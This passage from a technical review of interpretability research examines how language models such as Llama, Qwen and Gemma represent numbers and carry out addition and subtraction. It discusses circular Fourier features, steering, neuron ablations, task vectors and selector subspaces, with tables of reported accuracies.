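Here **w**_sin and **w**_cos are the directions of the two probes, and *ŝ* and *ĉ* are their current readings. The current point is at distance *r* = √(*ŝ*² + *ĉ*²) from the centre of the circle. The angle θ is 360° × *n*′/*T*, where *n*′ is the new sum. The factor α sets how far the new point is from the centre, and α = 1 keeps the original radius. They repeated the change for several periods, up to 50 for months.

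In the earlier example, "four months after March", steering changes the sum from 7 to 6. On the circle of period 10, this means moving from 252 degrees to 216. If *r* is 1, the readings change as follows:

| | Sine | Cosine | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position (7) | −0.95 | −0.31 | |
| New position (6) with α = 1 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0.6 |
| New position (6) with α = 10 | −5.88 | −8.09 | 9.2 |

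The published steering results use α = 10, which on average moved the answers to the intended targets in all four tasks. Steering was less reliable on individual questions. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

The amplification weakens the evidence that the circles are the whole mechanism. A change this large moves the state well outside its normal range, so it could overwhelm information about the original sum that is stored outside the circles. The swaps between tasks copied the donor's values without amplifying them, so the learned subspaces may contain part of the sum that the probes miss. The probes' directions may also be good for reading the sum but not quite match the ones that later layers use. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the study, calls the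 story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the amplification.

### Twenty-eight neurons

An MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Its contribution is

SiLU(**g** · **h**) × (**u** · **h**) × **d**

The neuron reads its input through the gate vector **g** and the up vector **u**, and writes its output along **d**. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays close to zero for large negative inputs. Multiplication is useful here because the angle-addition identities contain products such as cos *x* cos *y*. A neuron can read one operand through **g** and the other through **u**, although SiLU distorts the operand read through **g**.

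To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's **d** lies in the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. A vector entirely inside the subspace scores 1, while a random direction would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye. In layer 18, 28 neurons passed for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the hours neurons, and all of the months and weekdays neurons, are among the 28 for addition, which make up about 0.2% of the layer's neurons.

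The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle of the same period. Neurons with different periods write in orthogonal directions. The two neurons with period 100 matter only for plain addition, the only task in which the answer can exceed 100.

One neuron of period 5 shows how a group combines the inputs. In the hours task, its gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up projection responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both conditions hold for six hours after 15:00, where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The six neurons of period 5 produce the result together. For "four hours after 18:00", each adds an arrow on their circle, and the arrows sum to one that points approximately at 2, the remainder of 22.

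In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly read one operand through **g** and the other through **u**. The other 11 mix the operands in both, as all 28 do in plain addition. The mixing in plain addition is consistent with the lower IIA for its operands. *Assign and Add* shows that an adder doesn't need separate operands, since the MLP in that paper received a single sum of two vectors.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that calling this mechanism "an adder" suggests it is self-contained, although researchers have found "an interacting plurality". The six groups do different parts of the calculation, and damaging one should leave most of the others' work intact. They would still count as one executor if every task used them in the same way, but a researcher could also treat each group as a smaller module.

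### Damage to the neurons affects all four tasks

The table gives accuracy after four treatments of the layer-18 MLP, with offsets limited to one cycle for months, weekdays and hours:

| | Intact | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 neurons kept | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |
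| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |

Damaging a single small set of neurons impairs every task, which meets one of the conditions for a shared executor. The experimenters chose the 28 neurons using plain addition alone, so the effect on the other tasks was not guaranteed. But accuracy stays well above guessing when these neurons are set to zero, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the answer. The scores don't distinguish a wrong sum from a correct sum in the wrong format.

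Across offsets of up to 24 months, removing all the *other* neurons in the layer's MLP raised accuracy from 65% to 71%. (The paper labels this row as offsets 13 to 24. But 64.93% is 187 out of 288, the number of prompts for all 24 offsets, and the paper elsewhere gives 49% for the larger ones.)

Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on new wordings. It fell from 41% to 22% on a question about a deadline some days away, and from 19% to 13% on a question about the month in which a pregnant woman will give birth. The pregnancy question needs the same additions as the standard one, on which the intact model scores 81%, so a working adder is evidently not enough. The low score could come from a failure to deliver the right inputs to the adder or to convert its output.

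A different method finds many of the same neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked Llama's neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. The 40 highest-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28 previously identified for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. They then searched ten million prompts, without specifying a task, for neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group they found has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that support addition. Removing this group changed the completion of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four", although this example requires subtraction.

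The agreement is encouraging but is not fully independent confirmation. Three of the five authors also worked on the original study, and the data included extra prompts chosen for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

Other studies of Llama models also find reuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a shared circuit for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, and finds it necessary and sufficient. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury (2026) gave the model random numbers followed by the same numbers with a constant added. The model fetched the difference between neighbouring numbers with a mechanism similar to an induction circuit, then added it to the current number. As in *Assign and Add*, fetching the input and adding it are separate steps.

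Llama also reuses mechanisms for tasks other than addition. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a mechanism in Llama-3.1 70B that compares the current position with a target length. The model uses it for tasks as different as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words and ending a DNA sequence in the right place.

### Training the circles directly

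If Llama's errors come from imprecise circles, training the model to form more precise ones should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using months questions with sums of up to 96. Without this training, the model got 36.3% right overall, compared with 65.3% in the earlier study, where sums went up to 36.

They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. One version learned from the correct months in the usual way. The other never received the answers. Its training only moved the average position of each input month and each offset, as read at layer 18, towards an evenly spaced point on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Both versions trained only on sums of up to 24:

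| Accuracy by sum | 2–24 | 25–48 | 49–96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
| Adapter trained on answers | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Adapter trained on circles | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |

These are the best configurations from a broad search. When the researchers chose the settings by performance on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall, still far above the untuned model. Training the same shapes in random planes reduced accuracy to 28.4%, and assigning the values to the wrong points on the circles reduced it to 10.2%. The adapter barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

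The result supports the account of Llama's adder, since a wrong account would have been unlikely to yield a useful training target. But the trained circles don't produce the improvement by themselves. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles from the tuned model into the untuned one, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9%. These directions mainly encode the sum, since replacing their contents with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, while using the average for questions with the same offset gave 22.2%.

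The failure of the first swap is weaker evidence against the circles than it may seem. The trained circles represent the month and the offset, but the answer depends on their sum. That sum is already present in the state where the swap took place, so Llama has probably used the month and offset by then, and cleaner copies of them would come too late. The circles for the sum had also become more regular in the tuned models, but this swap did not include them. It is harder to explain why training only the circle of period 2, which records whether each input is odd or even, raised accuracy to about 63%. That information can't determine the month, so training must have improved other parts of the representation as well.

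Todd and colleagues were also surprised by where adapters worked. Small adapters trained on answers corrected nearly all errors on sums from 25 to 36 when placed in layer 14 or earlier, but barely helped in later layers. Llama had often represented the right sum even when it answered wrongly, which had suggested a fault in converting sums to months. That fault should be easiest to repair after layer 18. Perhaps the sum is often clear enough for Llama to express as a number but too noisy for the later layers to convert reliably to a month. The later layers can partly learn to compensate if training can change all their weights. Retraining layers 16 to 31 in full raised accuracy on sums from 25 to 48 from 23% to 57%, while retraining layers 0 to 15 raised it to 77%.

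## Small subspaces that carry which rule to apply

In the swaps between months and plain sums, something outside the swapped directions set the form of Llama's answer, but the experimenters did not search for it. Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, has studied such signals since 2023, when two groups found that a single vector can determine which task a model performs. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a model's answer often depends only on the new input and one *task vector* computed from the examples. For instance, the state at the last token of "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" can make a model answer "short" to a prompt that contains only "tall →". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar *function vector* by adding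 up the outputs of a few attention heads. It triggered the task even in ordinary text that looked nothing like the examples.

These vectors resemble a controller because they hold a rule without the input it applies to. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the vector as coming from a prompt with a different query, so it contains nothing explicit about the new one. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) says that researchers also typically average the vector over many prompts, which should remove information about particular word pairs. Function vectors often also carry the kind of output expected, such as a capital city, but Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working vector from that information alone.

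Later work confirmed the basic finding and added detail about how the vector forms. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention so that the last token could attend to only one example at a time, which gave them a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and reproduced most of its effect on the model's answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured such a sum. The heads also attend more to examples that fit only one rule. For instance, "3 → 5" would be more useful than "2 → 4", which fits both "add 2" and "double".

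But task vectors recover only part of the examples' effect, according to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective vectors came mostly from the colons just before an answer, so a model doesn't seem to keep a usable copy of the rule at every token. In the same paper, function vectors worked on Qwen3 models but failed on Gemma 3.

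### Three heads that carry the number to add

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the arithmetic rule "add *k*" (*k* is not the number of dimensions in a subspace here). Each prompt gave five examples with the same *k*, such as "5 → 12" and "31 → 38", followed by a query such as "20 →". In this case *k* is 7, so the correct answer is 27. Inputs ran from 1 to 100 and *k* from 1 to 30, and the model got 87% right. The model can't infer *k* from the query alone, whereas in earlier studies the query was often a clue to the task, since "Taylor Swift →" already suggests "singer".

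The model has 1,024 attention heads. For each head *h* and each *k*, Hu and colleagues averaged the head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, which gives a vector *h*ₖ. They combined these into a function vector

*v*ₖ = Σ *c*ₕ*h*ₖ

and added it to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. Gradient descent then adjusted the coefficients *c*ₕ, which had to stay between 0 and 1, to make the model answer *x* + *k*. A penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the coefficients pushed a head's coefficient towards zero unless the head helped. In the end, 33 heads had coefficients above 0.2, and the other 991 were all below 0.01.

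Most of the 33 turned out to matter little for *k*. Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average for one *k* with its average over all thirty, which removes *k* but keeps whatever the thirty tasks have in common, such as that the output should be a number. They could do this to 30 of the heads with little loss. The three that remained were one head in layer 13 and two in layer 15:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
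| Five examples, no intervention | 87% |
| No examples, vector from all 33 heads | 85% |
| No examples, *k* supplied by three heads | 79% |
| No examples, *k* supplied by the best two | 61% |
| No examples, *k* supplied by the best one | 21% |
| Five examples, *k* averaged out of the three heads | 43% |

The 33 heads that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' measure, which rates each head separately, reached only 31%, so the joint search made a large difference. Only the experiment in the last row damages the model while it learns from real examples. Averaging *k* out of the three heads halved accuracy to 43%, whereas doing the same to random trios of the other significant heads left it at 86% or more in 19 of 20 cases. But a model with no information about *k* should get only about one answer in thirty right, so a good deal of that information must still arrive by other routes.

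The rows without examples measure how well a vector conveys *k*, which is not quite the same as how much of the model's normal behaviour it explains. Hu and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the network, earlier than the layers where these heads write their output. Because the vector is an average, it can be less noisy than what the model computes from five examples. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, a single head's vector, multiplied by five, gave 95% accuracy, compared with 64% for the examples themselves.

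The Llama models all behaved similarly, but Qwen-2.5-7B did not. It answered 91% of prompts correctly from examples, but its best three heads conveyed *k* well enough for it to answer only 29% correctly, and using 210 heads raised that to only 34%. This method did not find a compact representation of *k* in that model.

### Six dimensions for one number

Each head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes through 128 dimensions. Hu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a head's output varies most as *k* changes, and six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six in each of the three heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

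They then looked for combinations of the six directions that rise and fall regularly with *k*, and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four track the units digit, so they have the same values for *k* = 7, 17 and 27. Only the directions with periods 25 and 50 distinguish these numbers. The two directions with period 10 could in principle identify the units digit without the others, if they form a circle with ten positions. The direction with period 2 helps separate neighbouring digits, which lie close together on such a circle but have opposite parity.

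When Hu and colleagues kept only the four units directions of the best head, the last digit of the answer was usually right even where the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four, wrong last digits accounted for almost all the errors. Separate parts should produce this pattern, although both parts here belong to a single number. Removing only the parity direction did little harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity is easy to get right because guessing works half the time, but the directions of period 10 may also supply parity information.

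### How the examples supply *k*

A head's output at the last token is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so its projection onto the six dimensions is a sum too:

**W**ₕ*h*(*p*) = Σ αₜ **W**ₕ**O**ₕ**V**ₕ**z**ₜ

Here *h*(*p*) is the head's output on prompt *p*, **W**ₕ projects onto the six-dimensional subspace, **z**ₜ is the residual stream at token *t*, αₜ is the attention weight from the last token to token *t*, and **V**ₕ and **O**ₕ are the head's value and output matrices. This exact identity splits the aggregated signal into what the head extracts from each token and the weight it gives that token. Both were largest at the answers in the examples.

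Hu and colleagues then used a prompt whose examples had different values of *k*. The signal from each example's answer matched that example's *k*, so "5 → 8" would contribute a signal for 3 and "20 → 31" a signal for 11. The subtraction that recovers *k* must therefore happen at the example's answer, before the head reads from it. Their analysis begins after that step, so it leaves at least this piece of arithmetic unexplained.

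When the examples agree, their signals seem to compensate for one another. For each *k*, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each of the five answers signalled the correct value over 100 prompts, and correlated these strengths for all ten pairs. In the best head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27. The net sum of −1.74 is a strong effect, because ten correlations among five quantities can't add up to less than −2.5. If the signals are scaled to equal variance, the variance of their total is about 30% of what it would be if they were independent.

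When the head extracts a noisy signal from one example, the signals from later examples tend to counteract it, which Hu and colleagues call self-correction. Only later examples can compensate, because tokens in these models can't attend to ones that come after them. However, the correlations don't establish that later examples respond to *errors*. The model might signal *k* less strongly once earlier examples have made it clear. Weakening the signal from the first example and measuring the others could test this. The effect is also weaker in the third head, and one of the three Qwen heads shows the opposite. Wang and colleagues do have causal evidence that examples influence one another. When they blocked attention between examples, the heads concentrated less on the unambiguous ones.

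### Is *k* a control signal or an operand?

Two causal models fit this task equally well. In the first, *k* picks one of thirty rules and the answer is *f*ₖ(*x*), so the six dimensions are a controller. In the second, the rule is always addition and *k* is one of its two inputs, so the answer is *x* + *k* and the six dimensions are part of the executor's input. If the base prompt demonstrates "add 5" and has 20 as its input, and the donor demonstrates "add 17", both models predict that swapping *k* will change the answer to 37. They also agree on every other swap of *k*, so interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

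Prompts with another operation would separate them. Let the donor teach "multiply by 3" instead. If the subspace carries only a number, the answer should be 20 + 3 = 23. If it carries the whole rule, the answer should be 20 × 3 = 60, and if it carries only the operation, 20 × 5 = 100. (Subtraction would make a poor donor, because "subtract 3" is also "add −3".)

Hu and colleagues studied only addition, but 23 seems the most likely result, because *k* looks like a number inside the model. If the model stored thirty unrelated rules, there would be no units digit to damage. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are also among those that Feucht and colleagues found for sums in Llama-3.1-8B. In their study, the offset in a question about months had reached the last token by layer 15, and the MLP in layer 18 added it. Hu and colleagues' three heads deliver *k* in layers 13 and 15, before the layer where that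 MLP adds. Perhaps the model then adds *k* the same way it adds any other second number. If so, swapping *k* = 7 into "six months after August" should change the answer from February to March.

The signal to add rather than multiply is probably somewhere else. It would be the same for all thirty values of *k*, so averaging over *k* would preserve it, and a search for directions that vary with *k* would miss it. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of the other 30 heads mainly handle the output's format. Some could also carry the signal to add.

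The three heads are still a controller in the weaker sense that applied to the lookup in *Assign and Add*, because they determine which number reaches the adder. The number is an operand, but supplying it can also be described as choosing a rule, since a function add(*k*, *x*) with two inputs is equivalent to a function that takes *k* and returns the rule "add *k*". Experiments can establish whether the number and the operation move separately, but whether the heads are called a "controller" depends on which of the equivalent causal models the researcher chose.

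Some rules avoid the problem because they contain no number. *Everything Everywhere All at Once: LLMs can In-Context Learn Multiple Tasks in Superposition* (2024) uses prompts such as "4@9=4" to teach a model to copy the first number. The experimenters averaged the task vector over 100 prompts with 60 examples each, then patched it in at the equals sign of a new query. The query contains both operands, so the rule is the only thing left for the vector to supply.

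The location of "add 1" in the network also varies. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts like "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5", where the model has to add one to an ordinary sum. In Llama-3 (8B), the heads that pass on the extra 1 are in layers 23 and 26, well after layers 13 and 15, as one would expect if the model has to finish the ordinary sum first.

### A selector for what is real and what is depicted

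A selector is easier to tell apart from the values when the values are colours. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han used prompts that give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, then name the object again at the end. A cup might be blue in reality and green in the painting. At the final "cup" in Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, where guessing would give 25%. The model therefore has both colours available and must select one. Steele and colleagues call the part of the state that selects a *router*, and the part that stores a colour a *value slot*.

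They used DAS to look for the router at that token in layer 34 of 36, with donor prompts about a painting. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the painted colour:

| Part of the state swapped | Switched |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction computed from the difference in averages | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
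| Four learned directions | 100% |

One learned direction scores 88%, which is 30 points above the random control and 72% of the possible improvement over it. Two learned directions achieve 92% of that improvement and four achieve all of it, so the results still support the claim that a small subspace controls which rule is applied. The direction computed from averages does no better than chance. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one learned direction was enough to reach 100%, compared with 58% and 70% for the random controls.

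Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to leakage, because the donor contains the painted colour and some of that information gets through regardless of which direction they swap. That much leakage is surprising, because one direction out of 2,048 would carry only about 0.05% of the squared difference between the two states in an ordinary swap. The 58.3% could also include prompts on which the untouched model would have named the painted colour anyway. The baseline also varies between experiments. Eight random directions switched only 28% to 38% of answers in the transfer tests described below, so each experiment needs its own control.

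Leakage is also a concern because, if the donor and base have the same painted colour, a successful swap may have moved the colour itself and not the selection. The late layer adds to this concern, since the heads that write the colours to Qwen's output are in layers 31 to 33. The most important evidence therefore comes from a control in which the two painted colours differ, much like using "9 − 2" as the donor for "7 + 3". The model then named the *base* prompt's painted colour, and the donor's colour appeared at a rate of 0.13 or less, as expected if the selector is separate from its values.

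Results from a second random control varied even more. In the steering test described earlier, where the hand-built direction fell within the range of twenty random ones, three random directions at a single layer switched from 2% to 57% of answers. The claim to have found a router therefore depends entirely on the learned subspaces.

### How general the selector is

Transfer is a harder test than beating random subspaces. Steele and colleagues learned an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to others, such as "Alice believes the cup is green" or "Yesterday the cup was green". They scored the result as

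transfer index = (rate on other kinds − random rate) / (rate on the same kind − random rate)

so 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as on the original kind.

| | Switched, same kind | Switched, other kinds | Transfer index (range over three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

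The researchers had decided in advance that a score of at least 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, but the lowest-scoring seeds for Qwen and Falcon3 do not. Four-dimensional subspaces did about as well as eight-dimensional ones. In every model, subspaces learned on paintings transferred least well.

The shared subspace may encode only whether the question asks for the real colour, rather than which context it asks about. Each of these prompts offers two colours, one real and one not, so that distinction would be enough to choose between them. The equivalent in arithmetic would be a switch between plus and minus that has no setting for multiplication. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the selectors for two unreal contexts, such as a painting and a belief, can be told apart when both are present.

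One experiment on larger models does find distinct selectors, one for what Alice believes now and one for what she used to believe. The two selector subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and swapping one had no effect on the other. However, at the token that holds the colour, a subspace learned on past beliefs worked for present ones at 90% of its original strength, compared with 3% for random directions. So the models use separate selectors for the two beliefs but store their colours in the same format.

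Processes that share a format may still read different directions. Qwen was given a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace learned from the colour the model reported changed that report every time and never changed the recipient. One learned from the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The split was less clean in Falcon3, where the first subspace also changed 49% of recipients, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. In arithmetic, a researcher who locates an operand by asking the model to repeat it could therefore find a subspace that the adder doesn't use.

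## Choosing between addition and subtraction in one model

In the "add *k*" experiments, Llama never had to choose an operation. The most direct way to test the hypothesis is with a model that answers both "7 + 3" and "7 − 3", because the model has to choose between operations and an experimenter can change the operator while keeping the operands the same.

If a model has a controller and a shared executor, both operations should represent numbers in the same way, and a small, separable signal should determine whether the model adds or subtracts. With Fourier features, that signal could be the switch *s* from the two-neuron example, +1 for plus and −1 for minus:

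cos(*x* + *s*·*y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − *s* sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *s*·*y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + *s* cos *x* sin *y*

To subtract, the model only has to flip the sign of the second number's sine. On the circle of period 10, 3 is at (−0.31, 0.95), and flipping the sign of its sine gives (−0.31, −0.95), the position of 7. For "7 − 3", the adder would receive 7 and 7. Their sum is 14, which ends in 4, the right answer.

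In the rival account, each operation has its own circuit, with its own neurons and perhaps its own directions for numbers. A network could also do both calculations every time and then use a controller to choose between the results.

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic seem to share number representations between addition and subtraction. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (ICML 2026), report that models trained on both operations use the same Fourier frequencies for both. The formulas above predict this, because changing a sine's sign doesn't change its frequency. Models trained on addition and multiplication mixed two sets of frequencies in the same embedding dimensions, which made targeted interventions harder. A training penalty that favours sparse frequencies within groups of dimensions separated the two sets. Addition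 and subtraction are therefore an easy case for a shared executor, but even here shared frequencies don't prove that there is a single adder, since two circuits could read the same embeddings.

### How the operator reaches the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the operator through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts with the same two numbers, one asking for their sum and the other for their product, and copied the output of one attention or MLP layer, at one token, from the first prompt into the second. They measured the effect as

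½ [(*P**(*r*) − *P*(*r*)) / *P*(*r*) + (*P*(*r*′) − *P**(*r*′)) / *P**(*r*′)]

Here *r* is the donor's answer, *r*′ is the base's answer, and *P* and *P** are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If the probability of the donor's answer rose from 2% to 6% and that of the base's answer fell from 60% to 40%, the effect would be ½(2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

The operator first had a large effect in early MLPs at its own token, then in attention and later MLPs at the last token. When only the operands differed, their effects followed a similar path, with attention mattering most in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. To find which of these layers hold the result, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of problems with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 dropped sharply, while the effect of attention stayed about the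 same. So attention seems to bring the inputs to the last token, where the MLPs compute the answer.

The operator and the operands therefore pass through the same layers in GPT-J, with no sign that they are separated by depth. The word-problem study described earlier did find different depths, so this may vary with the model or the wording. The operator and operands could still occupy different directions, but copying a whole layer's output can't test that, particularly when the two prompts have the same operands.

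When an expression contains two operations, a model also has to determine which to do first. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on the first-layer states of Llama 3.2-3B at the operator tokens. On test prompts, the probe predicted with 100% accuracy whether each operator comes first or second in the calculation.

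That score is surprisingly high. Tokens in Llama can't attend to later ones, so the multiplication sign should have the same state in "2\*(3+4)" and "2\*3+4", even though the multiplication is done after the addition in the first expression and before it in the second. Either the test set contained no such pairs, or the tokenizer joined the sign to the bracket that follows it. In either case, the score is evidence that the model represents this order, but not that it uses the representation.

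Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tried swapping individual coordinates between the two operators' vectors. On "2 + 3 \* 3", swapping the operators completely would give 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, whereas changing only the order of evaluation would give (2 + 3) × 3 = 15, so the experiment could in principle distinguish the two effects. They report changing the model's top answer in "multiple instances" and show two, but give no success rate. They picked the coordinates by how much each one favoured the wrong-order answer on the prompt being tested, so success on that prompt is weak evidence.

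### Gemma writes sums and differences in similar subspaces

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested Gemma4-12B-it, a model with 48 layers that accepts both text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions either as text or as a picture of the same expression. All operands and answers were between 0 and 99. For each of the four conditions, they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace at the last token, after layer 43, that carries the answer. They counted a swap as successful only if the model then wrote the donor's complete answer, including every digit:

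| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Image | 74.7% | 69.3% |

Next they used the subspace from one condition to make swaps in another. They scored the result on a scale where 0% is the effect of a random subspace, drawn from the directions in which the activations vary most, and 100% is the effect of the subspace learned for the condition being tested. Changing the operation but not the input format gave an average of 77.3%. Changing the format but not the operation gave 53.2%, so Gemma's subspace depends more on whether a problem is text or an image than on whether it is addition or subtraction. Rotating and rescaling one format's subspace to fit the other's raised the score across formats from 53.2% to 91.4%.

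The text subspaces for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45, compared with about 0.006 expected for random 22-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 3,840-dimensional residual stream. Subspaces found in repeated searches for the same operation overlapped by more than 0.45, so the addition and subtraction subspaces are similar but not identical. The multiplication subspaces formed a separate group.

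These results fit the prediction of shared number representations, but the swaps were made too late in the network to show a shared executor. The answer becomes readable in Gemma around layer 35, eight layers before the swaps. Separate circuits for addition and subtraction could have calculated the answers and then written them to the same place, since sums and differences are expressed in the same ten digits.

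Juan and colleagues show how much these swaps depend on writing digits. The output layer tells the ten digits apart using nine directions. When they removed those directions from the learned subspaces, the success rate fell below 1% in every condition, whereas removing nine random directions left it at 34% to 79%. The subspace for text addition also worked in 49% of cases on prompts such as "Repeat this number: 7 =", which need no arithmetic. (That figure counts the digit alone. Under the stricter test of the complete output, it was 1.5%.)

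They then split each subspace into a 9-dimensional part, which affects the digit Gemma is about to write, and a 13-dimensional part that the output layer can't read directly. Suppose the first part comes from a donor whose answer is 52 and the second from a donor whose answer is 57. Gemma then writes 5 and usually follows it with 7. Across such pairs, it produced the second donor's number in 69.2% of cases and the first donor's in 3.7%. Gemma has evidently computed the whole answer before it writes the first digit, and it keeps the rest in directions that later steps read through attention.

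Different directions clearly separate the current digit from the digits still to come, but this is not a separation between controller and executor. The 13-dimensional part also isn't specific to arithmetic, since its states are arranged in much the same way when Gemma repeats a number as when it has calculated one.

No intervention in the study changed the operator alone, because the base and the donor always shared an operation. In the nearest attempt, Juan and colleagues used three of the four conditions to estimate the states of the fourth, adding one shift for the input format and another for the operation. The estimates picked out the right number from 20 candidates 58.9% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. They did not insert these estimated states into the model, and even a successful insertion would not have been a controller swap. A controller swap has to change the answer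 from 10 to 4, whereas the operation shift connects states with the *same* answer, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39.

The hidden part of the subspace also influenced the next digit in a second model, Ministral-3-14B. But the learned subspaces were less effective there, with success rates of 30% to 40%, even though they had 32 dimensions.

### Neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama

The strongest evidence for separate circuits in a large model comes from *Modular Arithmetic* by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025). They studied three-digit problems without carrying or borrowing, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and looked for MLP neurons that respond to the digits in one position, such as the units digits 7 and 1 in 347 + 231.

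Swapping those neurons' activations often changed just one digit of the answer. For example, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the donor, swapping the units neurons should give 573. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates for subtraction were 49%, 19.5% and 51%.

Baeumel and colleagues then compared the 100 highest-ranked neurons for each operation, layer by layer. The two lists shared 19% of their neurons for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds, and the researchers conclude that the circuits are largely distinct. This is evidence against the simplest shared executor, in which subtraction negates the second number and then uses the same adder as addition. With that design, mostly the same neurons should rank highest for both operations.

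However, each layer has about 14,000 neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share about 0.7% of their entries. The measured overlap is 13 to 28 times that. The ranking is also noisy to an unknown degree, and comparing two lists made from different sets of *additions* would show how much overlap to expect from a single circuit. The lists are also short compared with the addition circuits, to which the method assigned about 60% of a layer's neurons. Since every donor had the same operation as its base, the swaps can't show whether addition and subtraction neurons are interchangeable.

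### Small transformers that prepare several answers and select one

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers from scratch, 23 of them on both addition and subtraction. The numbers had at least five digits, with one token per digit. Each answer began with a plus or minus sign. Most of the models that learned both operations made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each.

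These mixed models prepare up to three results for each pair of digits. For 7 and 3, they are:

| Calculation | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First digit plus second, modulo 10 | 0 | Addition |
| First minus second, modulo 10 | 4 | Subtraction with a positive answer |
| Second minus first, modulo 10 | 6 | Subtraction with a negative answer |

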